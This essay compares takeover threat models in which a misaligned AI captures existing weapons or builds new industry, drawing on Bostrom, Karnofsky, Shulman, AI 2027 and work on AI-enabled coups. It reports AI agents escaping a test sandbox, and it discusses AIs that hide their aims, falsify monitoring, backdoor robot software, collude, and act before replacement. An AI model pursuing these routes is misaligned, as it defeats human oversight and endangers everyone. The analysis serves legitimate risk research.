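# Capturing Existing Weapons or Building New Industry: Two Routes to Physical Power in AI Takeover Arguments

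## What an AI takeover would need from the physical world

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain power over humanity that people cannot reverse. Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses the term for AI systems seizing power in a way that leaves humans disempowered, and he points out that judging its likelihood requires answering empirical questions about future technology and the setting in which it will operate. One of those questions is how an AI system could acquire physical force, since software cannot by itself guard a power station or stop a column of tanks. Anyone who argues that AI could take over must therefore explain how it would gain control of machines that can. The two main answers in published accounts are that the AI takes control of existing weapons and factories, or that it gets new ones made for itself.

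The AI in these arguments is usually misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. It must be competent, but it need not be conscious, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists the belief that it must be conscious as a common misconception. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), concentrates on systems with advanced capabilities, the ability to make and carry out plans, and strategic awareness, which is roughly an understanding of what power over people would make possible. Later surveys, such as *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), repeat these three properties. The reason to expect such a system to seek power is that almost any goal becomes easier to reach with more resources, and harder to reach once people have switched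 the system off.

Writers often call the same danger "loss of control", as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes, but the phrase also covers much smaller events. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI applies it wherever humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, which summarises the panel's September 2026 report. An agent that escapes from a test for a few days would fit that description but would not be a takeover.

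By late 2026, AI agents had broken into real computer systems without authorisation, but none of these intrusions had put physical force under an AI's command. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* describes agents as models with a goal and with tools to act on the world. In the best documented case, agents running on two models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped the environment meant to keep them off the internet during an internal test of hacking skill. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store AI models and datasets. OpenAI calls this an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test, and says it discovered suspicious activity on 19 July. METR, a research nonprofit, found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 had traded messages on an unsanctioned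 board, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The count leaves out anything before 7 July because OpenAI had asked METR to examine only 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes. Google, Meta and Anthropic also acknowledged unauthorised access by their own models, which they traced to misconfigured tests. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' conduct. The computer scientist Stuart Russell considers the intrusions significant losses of control, but said in November that they were so far occurring "in cyberspace". IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations into outages that month at the US aviation regulator, a bank and Microsoft pointed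 to a router installation, a software bug and a capacity problem, rather than the superintelligence some people had suspected.

### Why software alone does not settle who rules

Hard power is the ability to compel by physical force, rather than by persuasion, money or hacking alone. Holden Karnofsky applies this standard in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. By "defeat" he means that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, and he explicitly excludes subtle manipulation.

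An AI system that lacks hard power is vulnerable because every copy runs on hardware in some building. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) explains that the most capable systems depend on expensive chips from a single dominant provider, which in turn relies on a dominant manufacturer, and that they run in large data centres that need a lot of power and cooling. People can unplug servers, cut power lines, stop chip deliveries or, in the extreme, bomb the buildings. Running many copies does not remove this weakness. Karnofsky, using a forecasting model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, estimates that whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, which is more than a hundred times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces. But he grants that if the copies' hostility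 became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers are located.

The exposure also supplies a motive for takeover. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) briefly argues that people would probably use whatever power they have to disable or correct a misaligned system, so the system has an incentive to take that power away from them. Military power is largely zero-sum, so the two sides could not both feel safe.

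Karnofsky does not find the off switch reassuring, because it works only if people notice the danger in time and agree to act. An AI might appear to do ordinary work on a company's servers while using them for something else, or recruit human allies to rent property in their own names. He imagines it acquiring what he calls a headquarters, where it could run servers and factories and build robots and military equipment, until governments hesitated to attack it as they now hesitate to attack many small countries. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks people could simply unplug the AI, but it concedes that the AI would need a source of weapons, or of something else armies fear. The warning time is the interval between the first sign people could notice and the moment they can no longer stop the takeover. An AI without force of its own would have to rely on concealment and human hesitation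 for that whole interval.

An AI that took over would still depend on the physical world. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs one debater's argument that an AI unable to sustain itself without human infrastructure would die out if civilisation collapsed. On this argument, AI systems would need to be self-sufficient to survive, meaning able to run, repair and replace their hardware and power supply without human labour.

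### Capturing, building and commandeering

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the powerful AI he expects would have no body but could control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. In theory, it could also design robots for its own use. His description therefore includes both routes in a basic form.

On the capture route, an AI gains control of weapons, command networks or arms factories that people built for their own use, either by seizing them or because people hand over control. On the build route, the AI has new robots, factories and weapons made for its own ends. Commandeering lies between the two, and involves taking over civilian machines such as vehicles, warehouse robots and automated plants. Like captured weapons, these machines already exist, but nobody made them for fighting and soldiers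 seldom guard them.

Other writers divide the subject differently. Carlsmith groups factories, laboratories, weapons systems, drones, vehicles and electrical grids together as automated infrastructure, which a misaligned AI could control more easily than anything that needs human hands. This grouping suits his question of how much an AI could do without human help. He singles out general-purpose robots and flexible automated manufacturing because whoever controls them can choose what to make next. Jake Steckler, a former company commander in the US military who thinks a takeover by force unlikely, distinguishes three approaches in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026): the AI takes control of our arsenal, builds its own, or gets militaries not to fight back. He counts taking over existing automated factories and persuading people to manufacture for the AI as part of building.

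Two questions sort the cases that such lists leave in doubt. For what purpose did someone make the machine? And who authorised its production?

| Purpose of the machine | Who authorised production | Label |
|---|---|---|
| People's military use | People | Capture |
| People's civilian use | People | Commandeering |
| The AI's own ends | People who do not know those ends | Authorised building, a form of the build route |
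| The AI's own ends | The AI, or accomplices acting for it | Building without authority |

A machine's category depends on the purpose that shaped its design or led to its production, even if it is later used for something else. If later use counted, every stolen tank would be classed as newly built.

The question of purpose matters because capturing weapons and building industry pose different problems of quantity. An AI that captures weapons needs a decisive share of a military force, meaning enough to defeat or deter the rest, and that share may already exist. An AI that builds industry starts with little and has to multiply it, so its prospects depend on the doubling time, which is how long a stock such as the number of robots takes to double. The question of authority affects the need for secrecy. A plant without permission has to hide from inspectors, tax offices and satellites or be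 ready to resist by force, while a plant with permission can operate openly.

### Three cases that strain the definitions

Suppose that an air force gives an AI standing control of a drone fleet because the AI flies it better than any human staff could. Under the test, this still counts as capture, even though the AI seized nothing, because the air force ordered the drones for its own wars. Steckler describes the most common version of the story he disputes in similar terms, with the military building AI-enabled drones and offloading control to the AI, which then takes them over. A willing transfer spares the AI the risk of breaking in and may raise no alarm, but the AI still receives a fleet that other people designed, along with its spare parts and ground crews. If the AI later specifies the next generation of drones, and shapes them for purposes the air force does not know about, those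 new drones belong to the build route.

A robot factory that people fund and an AI designs is harder to classify, because the investors want robots to sell while the AI wants robots it can use against them. This is authorised building, meaning production that people approve and pay for while an AI designs or directs it for ends they do not know. Karnofsky, for example, imagines AIs working with unwitting humans to manufacture large numbers of robots that the AIs could later take control of. This counts as building because the AI's ends shaped production before the robots left the factory. If the AI had played no part in the design and only gained control of the finished robots, it would have commandeered them. The two histories could look identical from outside, so the test works for scenarios whose writer states what the AI wants, but an inspector at the factory could not apply it. Authorised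 building also weakens the obvious objection that somebody would notice an AI building new industry, since people would notice the factory but might well welcome it.

Redirecting a weapons plant's output can involve both capturing and building. An AI that gains control of the plant has captured it, because people built it to arm themselves. The AI has also captured any finished missiles in the storeroom and any it diverts on their way to the army that ordered them. Missiles that the plant later makes on the AI's orders count as built, because they are new weapons for the AI's own ends. Steckler classifies the whole episode as building, which is reasonable for someone counting where the weapons come from. Separating the two parts shows that the AI faces two obstacles in turn. It must first win control of a guarded site, and then keep steel, explosives and workers arriving long enough to produce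 something. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes a similar hybrid, in which AI systems design weapons more powerful than any under human control and gain access to facilities that can manufacture them.

Most detailed scenarios will mix the two routes in this way, so the labels "built" and "captured" apply to individual machines rather than to whole campaigns. In one contribution to the forum discussion *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an AI builds humanoid robots to operate human machinery, not to serve as weapons. The AI would build the robots but capture the excavators and lorries they drove. The same contributor thinks an AI-run country would be most vulnerable to outside strikes while it was building this infrastructure.

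### Threats, persuasion and biological attack

Takeover stories seldom involve machines alone. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) mentions new biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and an AI working with terrorists or hostile states to make a war between great powers more likely. Steckler's third approach is to threaten, extort or cajole leaders until they order their forces to stand down. An AI could combine any of these methods with either route, but none is another way to acquire machines.

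To make a credible threat, an AI needs the means to carry it out. Steckler's example is control of the American nuclear arsenal, which the AI would first have to capture. Persuasion can remove an opponent, as when a general orders his troops to stay in barracks, but it doesn't give the AI any new physical assets in that case. If the AI persuades the general to hand over a missile force, it has captured existing weapons, and if it persuades a minister to pay for a robot plant that it has designed for a hidden purpose, the result is authorised building.

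A biological attack could kill or disable the people who would resist, but also the people who keep power stations running and make chips. *AI Emergency Preparedness* therefore describes an AI that researches robotics, nanomachines and chip manufacturing so that it can rebuild the infrastructure it needs after a takeover. In this scenario, building new industry comes after the attack.

An AI with few robots might also rule by threatening to release a pathogen, so that frightened people carried out its orders. This would be hard power, because the AI would be compelling people with the threat of physical harm. It would still need a laboratory to produce the pathogen. As with a drone, either people built the laboratory for their own work and lost control of it, or it was built to serve the AI. The AI would also need human workers for every repair to its hardware until it had machines that could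 do the job.

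## Which route the main takeover scenarios assume

In the best-known takeover scenarios, the AI rarely captures an existing military. In the earliest ones it secretly makes new weapons, while in later ones people do much of the building for it, believing they are getting rich or arming against a rival. A comparison of these scenarios has to cover what machines the AI controls when people can no longer stop it, who made them and why, how long that took, and what keeps people from fighting back.

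### Secret weapons in the early accounts

Karnofsky calls the version in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* the "standard" argument. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book's sixth chapter, divides Bostrom's takeover into four phases. First, researchers make a "seed AI" that gradually becomes useful for improving itself. The AI then takes over that work and sets off an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement speeds up the next. Next, it prepares in secret, pretending to be nice and escaping human control if necessary. Finally, it acts openly and may begin by killing people so that nobody can oppose it.

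The AI gets its physical means from what Bostrom calls superpowers, skills in which it substantially exceeds the rest of civilisation combined. Hacking lets it steal money, hardware and infrastructure, and technology research lets it create military force. Karnofsky, in his recap on Cold Takes, adds that the AI could develop weapons that are quick and cheap to build yet strong enough to overpower human militaries. Such weapons would be new and would serve only the AI, so making them counts as building without authority. Any infrastructure the AI stole would count as captured or commandeered, depending on what people had built it for.

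Neither summary explains which factory makes the weapons, how long production takes or who does the manual work. Both rely on the AI's intelligence to solve these problems, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that it could. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans their spectacular physical power. Davis replied, in a review quoted in the reading-group guide, that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. His point means that an account of cheap superweapons needs more than the premise that the AI is very clever, though it does not rule such weapons out.

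Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, has proposed a way to make things without factories. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, an interview from June 2023, the researcher Carl Shulman said that Yudkowsky's original version used nanotechnology of the kind associated with Eric Drexler, in which tiny artificial machines copy themselves. Because some people doubt that such machines are possible, Shulman said, Yudkowsky had recently begun to mention replicating systems made from biological parts, which a computer could control and set to physical tasks.

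Almost all the work in this scenario is design, which an AI can do by thinking. Once the first specimen exists, it multiplies by itself. In the first part of the interview, Shulman told the Dwarkesh Podcast that some bacteria divide every 20 to 60 minutes in ideal conditions, and that the fastest cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight, can double in a day. An AI with machines that multiplied like this would not need car factories or investors, so it could build without anyone's permission. It is unclear whether the chemistry would work and who would put together the first specimen. Shulman agrees that the technology would make a takeover much easier if it proved feasible, but he prefers not to base his argument on it.

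Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also expects secrecy. Its *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* predicts that an artificial superintelligence would avoid alarming anyone until it was confident that a first strike would succeed. If it acted visibly before then, it would probably do so to sow chaos or distract important people. Meanwhile, it would improve its software and acquire more and better hardware to think faster.

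Patel, the podcast's host, suggested how Yudkowsky might defend the missing steps in these stories. A superhuman chess program will almost certainly beat you, but you cannot predict its moves, because if you could you would play as well as the program. Shulman accepts that nobody can name the exact security hole or the DNA sequence of a future pathogen, but he thinks that if an event is likely, it should not be very hard to sketch some rough ways it could happen. A chess commentator, for example, can explain that strong players first build a better position and later convert it into captures. Shulman's view seems better, because the chess program starts with a full set of pieces, while the dispute is over whether the AI would have any equivalent resources.

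### Karnofsky's mixture of routes

Karnofsky (2022) makes an argument meant to hold even if AI systems are no cleverer than people. By default, he expects companies to run huge numbers of them because it is profitable. In time the AIs take part in high-level business decisions, and perhaps operate cars, robots, military drones and aircraft. They mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to act together. He compares them to a population on the eve of a civil war that avoids isolated revolts because they would fail.

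In this version, AIs already control many of the machines before any fighting starts. The military drones would count as captured, though humans would have handed them over willingly, and the cars and civilian robots would count as commandeered. Karnofsky does not think these machines are enough while the AIs' servers remain exposed, so his AIs also need their headquarters. They could defend it themselves if they already flew enough drones, or they might otherwise make a deal with a government for protection.

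The headquarters could then grow as a company does, by earning money and buying land, computers and factories. Karnofsky suggests it could become strong enough to win by making overwhelming amounts of military equipment, by breaking into so many computer systems that it could disable or control most other people's equipment, or by developing an extremely powerful weapon such as a pathogen. AIs elsewhere would support the attack. People could shut down the AIs they caught, but would then struggle to get much use out of their own servers and robots.

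All four labels from the two-question test apply somewhere in this account. For example, weapons made at the headquarters are unauthorised building, even if a human ally owns the property on paper, and the robots that people unwittingly manufacture with back doors are authorised building. Karnofsky presents these as options the AIs could combine rather than as a forecast, which is fair for an essay about whether AI could win at all. But he gives no production figures or timetable for the headquarters, so a reader cannot work out whether it would outgrow the world's armies before one of them bombed it.

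He also considers a world where people restrict human-level AI to a tiny share of the available computing power. A single AI might then hack into enough servers to make a few copies of itself and recruit some human allies. The allies would rent more servers and could look to outsiders like an ordinary quantitative trading firm. This AI starts with almost nothing and has to pay for everything with money it has earned or stolen.

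### An army that stops taking orders

In Shulman's 2023 account, the AI first defeats human oversight without anyone noticing. The tools for training an AI, monitoring it and perhaps one day detecting its lies are all software, and they run on the same kind of servers as the AI. If the AI hacks those servers, or leaves weaknesses in code that people ask it to write, it can falsify what its supervisors see. The false reports convince them that the safety problem is under control, so they keep building chip plants, computers and robots.

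Countries also have a military reason to expand their industry quickly. Shulman argues that a country one or two years ahead in AI can put off building robot armies that might one day overthrow it. In a close race, each side fears being helpless against a rival whose industry expands first, so it authorises its own expansion. Once the industry exists, it can produce military equipment quickly. Shulman suggests that the takeover might consist of a largely automated military disobeying a human order. By then that military, possibly only months old, dwarfs anything that people still control directly.

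Shulman thinks the car industry could supply the machines. At the time of the interview, factories made a few hundred thousand industrial robots a year, compared with more than 60 million cars. Judging by the mass of machinery produced, he says converted car plants could make a billion human-sized robots a year. A rough calculation supports this estimate. If an average car weighs, say, 1.5 tonnes, 60 million cars weigh 90 million tonnes, enough for a billion robots of 90 kilograms each. Comparing by mass gives a high estimate, though, and Shulman concedes that a kilogram of high-end robot costs more than a kilogram of car.

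Robot hands are scarce and expensive, so people would do the manual work at first. Shulman imagines untrained workers wearing smartphones on headsets while an AI watches through the camera and tells them what to do. He estimates that physical hand movements make up only about a tenth of present-day work, which leaves billions of underused hands. Human labor would lose its value once there were nearly as many robots as people, since robots could work around the clock.

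Shulman expects the doubling time of this industry to fall below a year, and later to months. The main difficulty is the cost of capital. A company can now spread the cost of a factory over ten years, but an economy that doubles every year has to earn most of the return in the first year, which makes the capital cost of each robot roughly ten times higher. He thinks that mass production, better designs and the disappearance of most wages would reduce costs by about the same factor. His estimate uses known kinds of robot and historical kinds of improvement, so readers can dispute each figure, which they cannot do with Bostrom's cheap superweapons.

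In Shulman's story, governments order a robot army for their own defence, but AI systems design its software to be vulnerable. Because the AI's goals shape the robots before anyone switches them on, the army is a case of authorised building rather than capture. Shulman adds that a formal army may not be necessary, because AI would be operating all the industrial robots anyway.

Patel objected that people would surely not give one AI unrestricted access to every robot. Shulman replied that dividing up the access does not help if compromised AI systems have written all the software. His reply depends on the AIs having already subverted the computers meant to control them, and on none of them working for people. If so, most of the takeover has already happened before the first robot leaves the factory. Shulman describes the plotters' position as astonishingly difficult, because they would have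 to perform well on every task that people could check, including requests for plans to suppress a robot rebellion. He put the chance of a forcible takeover at one in four or one in five.

#### If the AI cannot wait

An AI might also act before people have built any equipment for it to use, because it expects a newer model to replace it or fears that someone will discover its plot. Shulman thinks it would then rely on methods that need a lot of knowledge and little equipment. It could steal money and hire people, but he says that tens of billions of dollars would not pay for a nation-scale military. A pathogen that could kill most people would achieve more. He compares it to a superpower's nuclear weapons, since governments might hesitate to destroy the AI's servers if it could retaliate by killing most of their citizens.

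The AI could use the standoff to build robots and other infrastructure that would survive without people. It might also offer advanced technology to countries that had fallen behind, in exchange for server farms and workers to build its robots. Better targeting and analysis of sensor data would make its allies' existing forces more effective until new equipment arrived. Patel doubted that even a hostile government would be foolish enough to accept, and Shulman answered that each government might worry that another would accept first.

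This branch does not fit the two-question test neatly. The closest label is building without authority, with frightened or ambitious governments as accomplices. It is not authorised building as defined here, because the robots serve the AI's ends and the governments that allow them know at least roughly whom they are helping. Shulman does not say how long the AI would need to become independent of people, and until then it would still be vulnerable to attack.

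### *AI 2027* and its robot economy

The most detailed of these stories is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), which follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It has two endings, and the AI takes over in the "race" ending. The team has since explained that 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their median dates were somewhat later. By September 2025 the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median of 2029, but a delay of a few years would not change the order of events in the story.

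#### Losing control, September to December 2027

In September 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. Adding random noise to the model improves its performance on some safety research, as if it had been using its abilities to sabotage the work. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the press in October. DeepCent is only two months behind, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the model.

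Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose purpose is to make the world safe for Agent-4. China offers major concessions for a pause, but the President agrees with OpenBrain's leaders that there is no reason to stop while they are winning. By December, senior officials talk to Agent-5 for hours every day. It could plausibly attempt a coup now, but people could probably still shut it down, so it prefers to gain influence through ordinary politics. In the story, this is probably the last month in which people have a plausible chance of keeping control.

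#### Building the robots, 2028

The physical build-up starts only after this. Agent-5 persuades the US military that China is using AI to develop drones, robots, hypersonic missiles and the means for a nuclear first strike. It promises that within a few months it can provide weapons able to resist anything China produces. Senior officers are uneasy about taking humans out of the loop, but they speed up the use of Agent-5 in the armed forces and the arms industry. Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. The US and Chinese AIs have already agreed to support each other against the humans.

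To build faster, both governments set up special economic zones where they waive most regulations and let AI do the planning. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars, and high pay attracts people who have lost their jobs to AI. Agent-5 directs these workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, down to the details of factory construction. Some of the new capacity makes consumer goods and some makes weapons, but most of it makes more factories. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million new robots a month. Without outside trade, the zones' economy would double in about a year, and trade with the human economy makes it grow even faster.

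In an interview with Rodriguez (2025), *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo says that a company with a superintelligence would start by converting car factories to make robots, either buying the factories or working with their owners. Only some of the robots would look like people. Others would be mining machines, construction robots and autonomous vehicles, in whatever mixture would best help to build more factories. He takes the American mobilisation in the Second World War as his precedent and thinks that superintelligent management could make the conversion about five times faster.

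#### A false peace and the killing, 2029 and 2030

By 2029 both countries have new missiles and interceptors, insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers, and larger drones to hunt the small ones. Instead of going to war, they agree to end the arms build-up and replace their AIs with a joint system, Consensus-1. It is supposed to care about everyone, but it inherits the goals of the two misaligned AIs and no longer has a rival. Governments create more economic zones around the world. People know that the machines could overpower them, but they grow more trusting with each week that passes without trouble.

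The robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean by early 2030. Governments and the media are under the AI's influence, so it easily gets permission to expand into areas where people live. It builds around the residents for about three months. In mid-2030, it releases a dozen slow-acting biological weapons in major cities, waits until they have infected almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors.

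#### What the robots and weapons are for

The factories and robots are clear examples of authorised building, since people pay for them in order to get richer and avoid losing to a rival state. The new drones and missiles also count as authorised building, since the AI argues for them and designs them too. Agent-5 captures older forces through a handover, when the military places them under its direction. The AI builds the biological weapons without authorisation.

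These machines do little of the fighting. The pathogens kill nearly everyone, and the drones kill the survivors. The arms race matters more for the reasons it gives generals to remove human control and governments to waive the rules on factories. The robots matter mainly because they let the AI survive without human workers. In the short version of *AI 2027*, the AI releases the bioweapon only once it has enough robots.

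A long construction period doesn't necessarily help the defenders much. The robot build-up takes about two years, from 2028 to the middle of 2030, and everyone can see it. But the last plausible chance to act comes in December 2027, three or four months after the first strong warning in September and before the special economic zones exist.

The robot figures are harder to accept. If, for illustration, output starts at a million robots a month at the end of 2028 and doubles every year, the factories would have added about 32 million robots by the middle of 2030. Economic growth in the story also speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly thirty-two times. Dividing the human economy's doubling time of about twenty years by thirty-two gives seven to eight months, and robot output that doubled at that rate would add about 46 million robots over the same period. Even that is less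 than one robot for every hundred people. The AI would be giving up almost all human labor at that point, so each robot would have to do the work of a great many people, or the doubling time would have to fall much further during 2029.

The paper suggests that the doubling time could fall further, since a car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year, and many plants and insects double in weeks. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that a fully autonomous robot economy could in principle double every few weeks, and possibly every few hours. But grass needs only sunlight, water and soil, while a robot needs chips, motors and refined metals from many different plants. The biological comparison shows that rapid growth is physically possible, but it doesn't show that a converted car industry could reach it within eighteen months.

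The main text of AI 2027 does not say who makes the pathogens or where. It also has its AI, Agent-5, win over nearly every important institution in about a year. AI 2027 argues that the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That level of skill is easier to believe sufficient for getting factories built, which investors want anyway, than for getting two rival militaries to let AI remove people from the chain of command.

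### The scenarios side by side

| Scenario | What the AI has at the decisive moment | Who made it, and why | Time to acquire it | What ends resistance | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2014), as summarised in *Superintelligence 8* and Cold Takes | Cheap, powerful new weapons | The AI, to carry out its plan | Not stated | The weapons, perhaps in a surprise attack | Building without authority |
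| Yudkowsky's proposal, as Shulman described it to Dwarkesh Podcast | Tiny machines or organisms that copy themselves | The AI designs them and they multiply | Not stated, but biological examples double in a day or less | Not stated | Building without authority |
| Karnofsky (2022) | Drones, vehicles and robots already in use, plus arms from a headquarters | Companies and armies, for profit and defence; the AI and its allies, for the headquarters | Not stated | Greater numbers, disabled equipment or pathogens | All four labels |
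| Shulman (2023), if the AI waits | An automated military and robot industry | Governments and companies, for growth and from fear of rivals | Doubling time under a year, then months | The military stops obeying people | Authorised building |
| Shulman (2023), if the AI acts early | Pathogens, then robot sites and allied armies | The AI, with governments that give in or make deals | Not stated | Threats of mass death, and offers of technology | Building without authority |
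| *AI 2027* (2025) | A robot economy, new weapons and pathogens | The United States and China, for growth and an arms race; the AI, for the pathogens | About two years | Political influence, then pathogens and drones | Mainly authorised building |

None of the scenarios in the table depends mainly on seizing an existing arsenal. Captured forces play a supporting role, such as the drones that might guard Karnofsky's headquarters or the units that officers place under Agent-5. In half the scenarios, pathogens could do the decisive damage, and the AI needs robots more as workers to replace the people it kills than as soldiers.

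### Why the stories differ

The assumed speed of AI progress affects what machinery already exists for an AI to use. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, distinguishes two possible limits. The first is on progress in AI itself, for example from a shortage of computing power, and the second is on automating the economy, because factories and regulatory changes take time. If both limits hold, AI improves gradually over decades, and society automates along the way. *AI 2027* rejects the first limit on the grounds that cleverer researchers use computing power more efficiently. Its AI therefore becomes superintelligent while the world still has few robots.

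Agent-5 waits and lets people build for it, whereas Bostrom's AI builds in secret. The route therefore depends on speed and on whether the AI can hide its aims for as long as construction takes. In Shulman's two branches, which start from much the same technology, an AI that can hide its aims gets a robot army from its victims, while one that fears discovery turns to pathogens and threats.

The assumed technology determines whether the AI needs people's permission. Machines that grow from a single specimen can stay hidden until they are widespread. Ordinary robots need metal, electricity and factories the size of car plants, and an AI could not easily hide the production of a million robots a month. A writer who leaves out nanotechnology therefore has to explain why people would tolerate the factories, and military rivalry is a convenient explanation. Shulman says he sets disputed technologies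 aside to be concrete about less discussed possibilities. His choice makes the argument easier to examine, but it isn't evidence that an AI would choose ordinary robots.

What an AI starts with depends on how much is already automated, as a single essay by Karnofsky shows most clearly. If companies and armies already use AI everywhere, his AIs start with drones, vehicles and robots, but if people have held back from deploying AI, a lone AI has to start with hacked servers and rented property. In *AI 2027*, the economy and the armed forces automate during the story at the AI's urging, so the AI creates the conditions that Karnofsky's first scenario assumes.

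### Have writers moved away from secret building?

The two oldest arguments, Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's, rely on new weapons or machines that the AI makes without permission. Karnofsky's 2022 essay combines machines taken over from humans with a secret base. In Shulman's main scenario and in *AI 2027*, people knowingly pay for the robots and factories and are mistaken only about who will control them.

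Both ideas were present early on, so the change is one of emphasis. In the discussion under the 2014 reading-group guide, one participant feared an AI that worked within an accepted institution, such as a national military, until it was too late to stop it. Another thought an AI running a shipping company would be more worrying than one trading shares, because it would know how to deal with the physical world. Secret building also remains part of the discussion. Yudkowsky was still discussing self-copying machines in 2023, and the pathogens in *AI 2027* are a secret weapon like those in earlier scenarios.

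The number of works is also too small to establish a trend, and they are not independent, since Karnofsky discussed his essay with Shulman. The comparison relies on Shulman's description of Yudkowsky's view and omits the scenario in Yudkowsky's book with Soares and Joshua Clymer's 2025 story *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*. If both of those relied on secret building, the recent works would be about evenly divided.

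## Taking control of weapons that already exist

An AI that captured an army would avoid the slowest part of building one, since the weapons would already exist. Yet captured forces are secondary in the main scenarios, partly because controlling an army requires more than access to its equipment.

A person or a machine can control a military force by physically possessing it, by giving orders that others obey, or by being the system that carries the orders out. Rebels who drive a tank out of a depot have possession of it. A general hundreds of miles away controls tanks because their crews follow his orders. A drone's autopilot controls the drone by steering it, even though it has no authority over anyone.

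Software would need robots or human accomplices to seize a depot and guard it. It could issue orders instead, but these would work only as long as the people receiving them believed they were genuine and worth obeying. An AI that already carries out the orders needs no guards and does not have to convince anyone. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical case in which an operator discovers that a military logistics system is using unreliable data and suspends its authority to redirect shipments. The main screen confirms the suspension, but a software agent working for the system keeps changing the shipments through a separate service. The operator's command no longer affects the cargo, even though nobody has stolen anything or forged an order.

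Most arguments for capture place the AI in the middle of a chain of command, where it would have two of these forms of control because it would carry out orders from above and issue its own to the units below.

### The argument for capture

The argument has five steps:

1. Militaries replace soldiers with autonomous systems, both in the field and in the chain of command.
2. Autonomous systems carry out orders that a soldier might have questioned or refused.
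3. Control of the force therefore narrows to a few points.
4. A misaligned AI occupies one of those points or gains access to it.
5. Through that point, it controls a decisive share of the force.

The argument can fail at any step. Autonomous weapons might remain rare, or engineers might build them to reject some orders. A military could automate heavily but keep its command systems separate from one another. The AI it relied on might be trustworthy. An AI that captured a large force might still face a larger one.

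In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, a Forethought article, Torges (2026) explains how control could narrow. He describes a military as a network of nodes, each of which turns its orders into more specific ones for the nodes below. An order to take an island becomes orders to steer a ship to certain coordinates, prepare the landing craft and fire on particular targets. The network acts as one because the lower nodes obey, but human nodes keep a little independence. They can question an order that doesn't match what they see, delay a reckless one, or refuse a plainly unlawful one. People partway down the network may therefore stop a corrupted order from the top.

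Machines that always obeyed would remove this obstacle. Torges sees the change starting with the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a programme in which one crewed aircraft directs a handful of drones instead of human wingmen. In the next stage, a human gives a broad goal, such as suppressing the air defences in an area, to a lead drone, or mothership, which works out what each drone in the swarm should do. If a military replaced humans in this way at every level below the top, one person would command a network that passed on any order. An AI directly beneath that person would be almost as well placed, since every order would go through it.

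The danger grows well before a military reaches that extreme. Torges argues that it depends on how few nodes control a decisive share of the force, and by default that number falls with every human removed from the chain. The defence analyst Paul Scharre likewise told Rodriguez that the dramatic change from swarms is in command and control more than in the drones themselves, because machines can coordinate faster and on a larger scale than people.

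### Soldiers as a check on power

Torges names three actors who could exploit this concentration: a foreign attacker, an insider staging a coup, and a misaligned AI. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines the insider. Tom Davidson, who worked on that report, said in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) that in a military coup, some members of the military direct it. Those members need followers, and even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse to help. This dependence spreads power through society. Replacing these people with AI systems loyal to one person would remove the need to win anyone over.

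This can happen without a deliberate plot. In one scenario in the Forethought report, military officials rush to buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. The robots would then obey some illegal orders, including ones that could help with a coup.

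A misaligned AI would benefit from the same missing check, and it might also benefit from the coup. The Forethought report considers plotters who unknowingly rely on an AI that only pretends to share their aims. Their coup might succeed until the AI seized power itself. In that case, the plotters would have gathered the force under one command for the AI, so it would not have had to break into anything.

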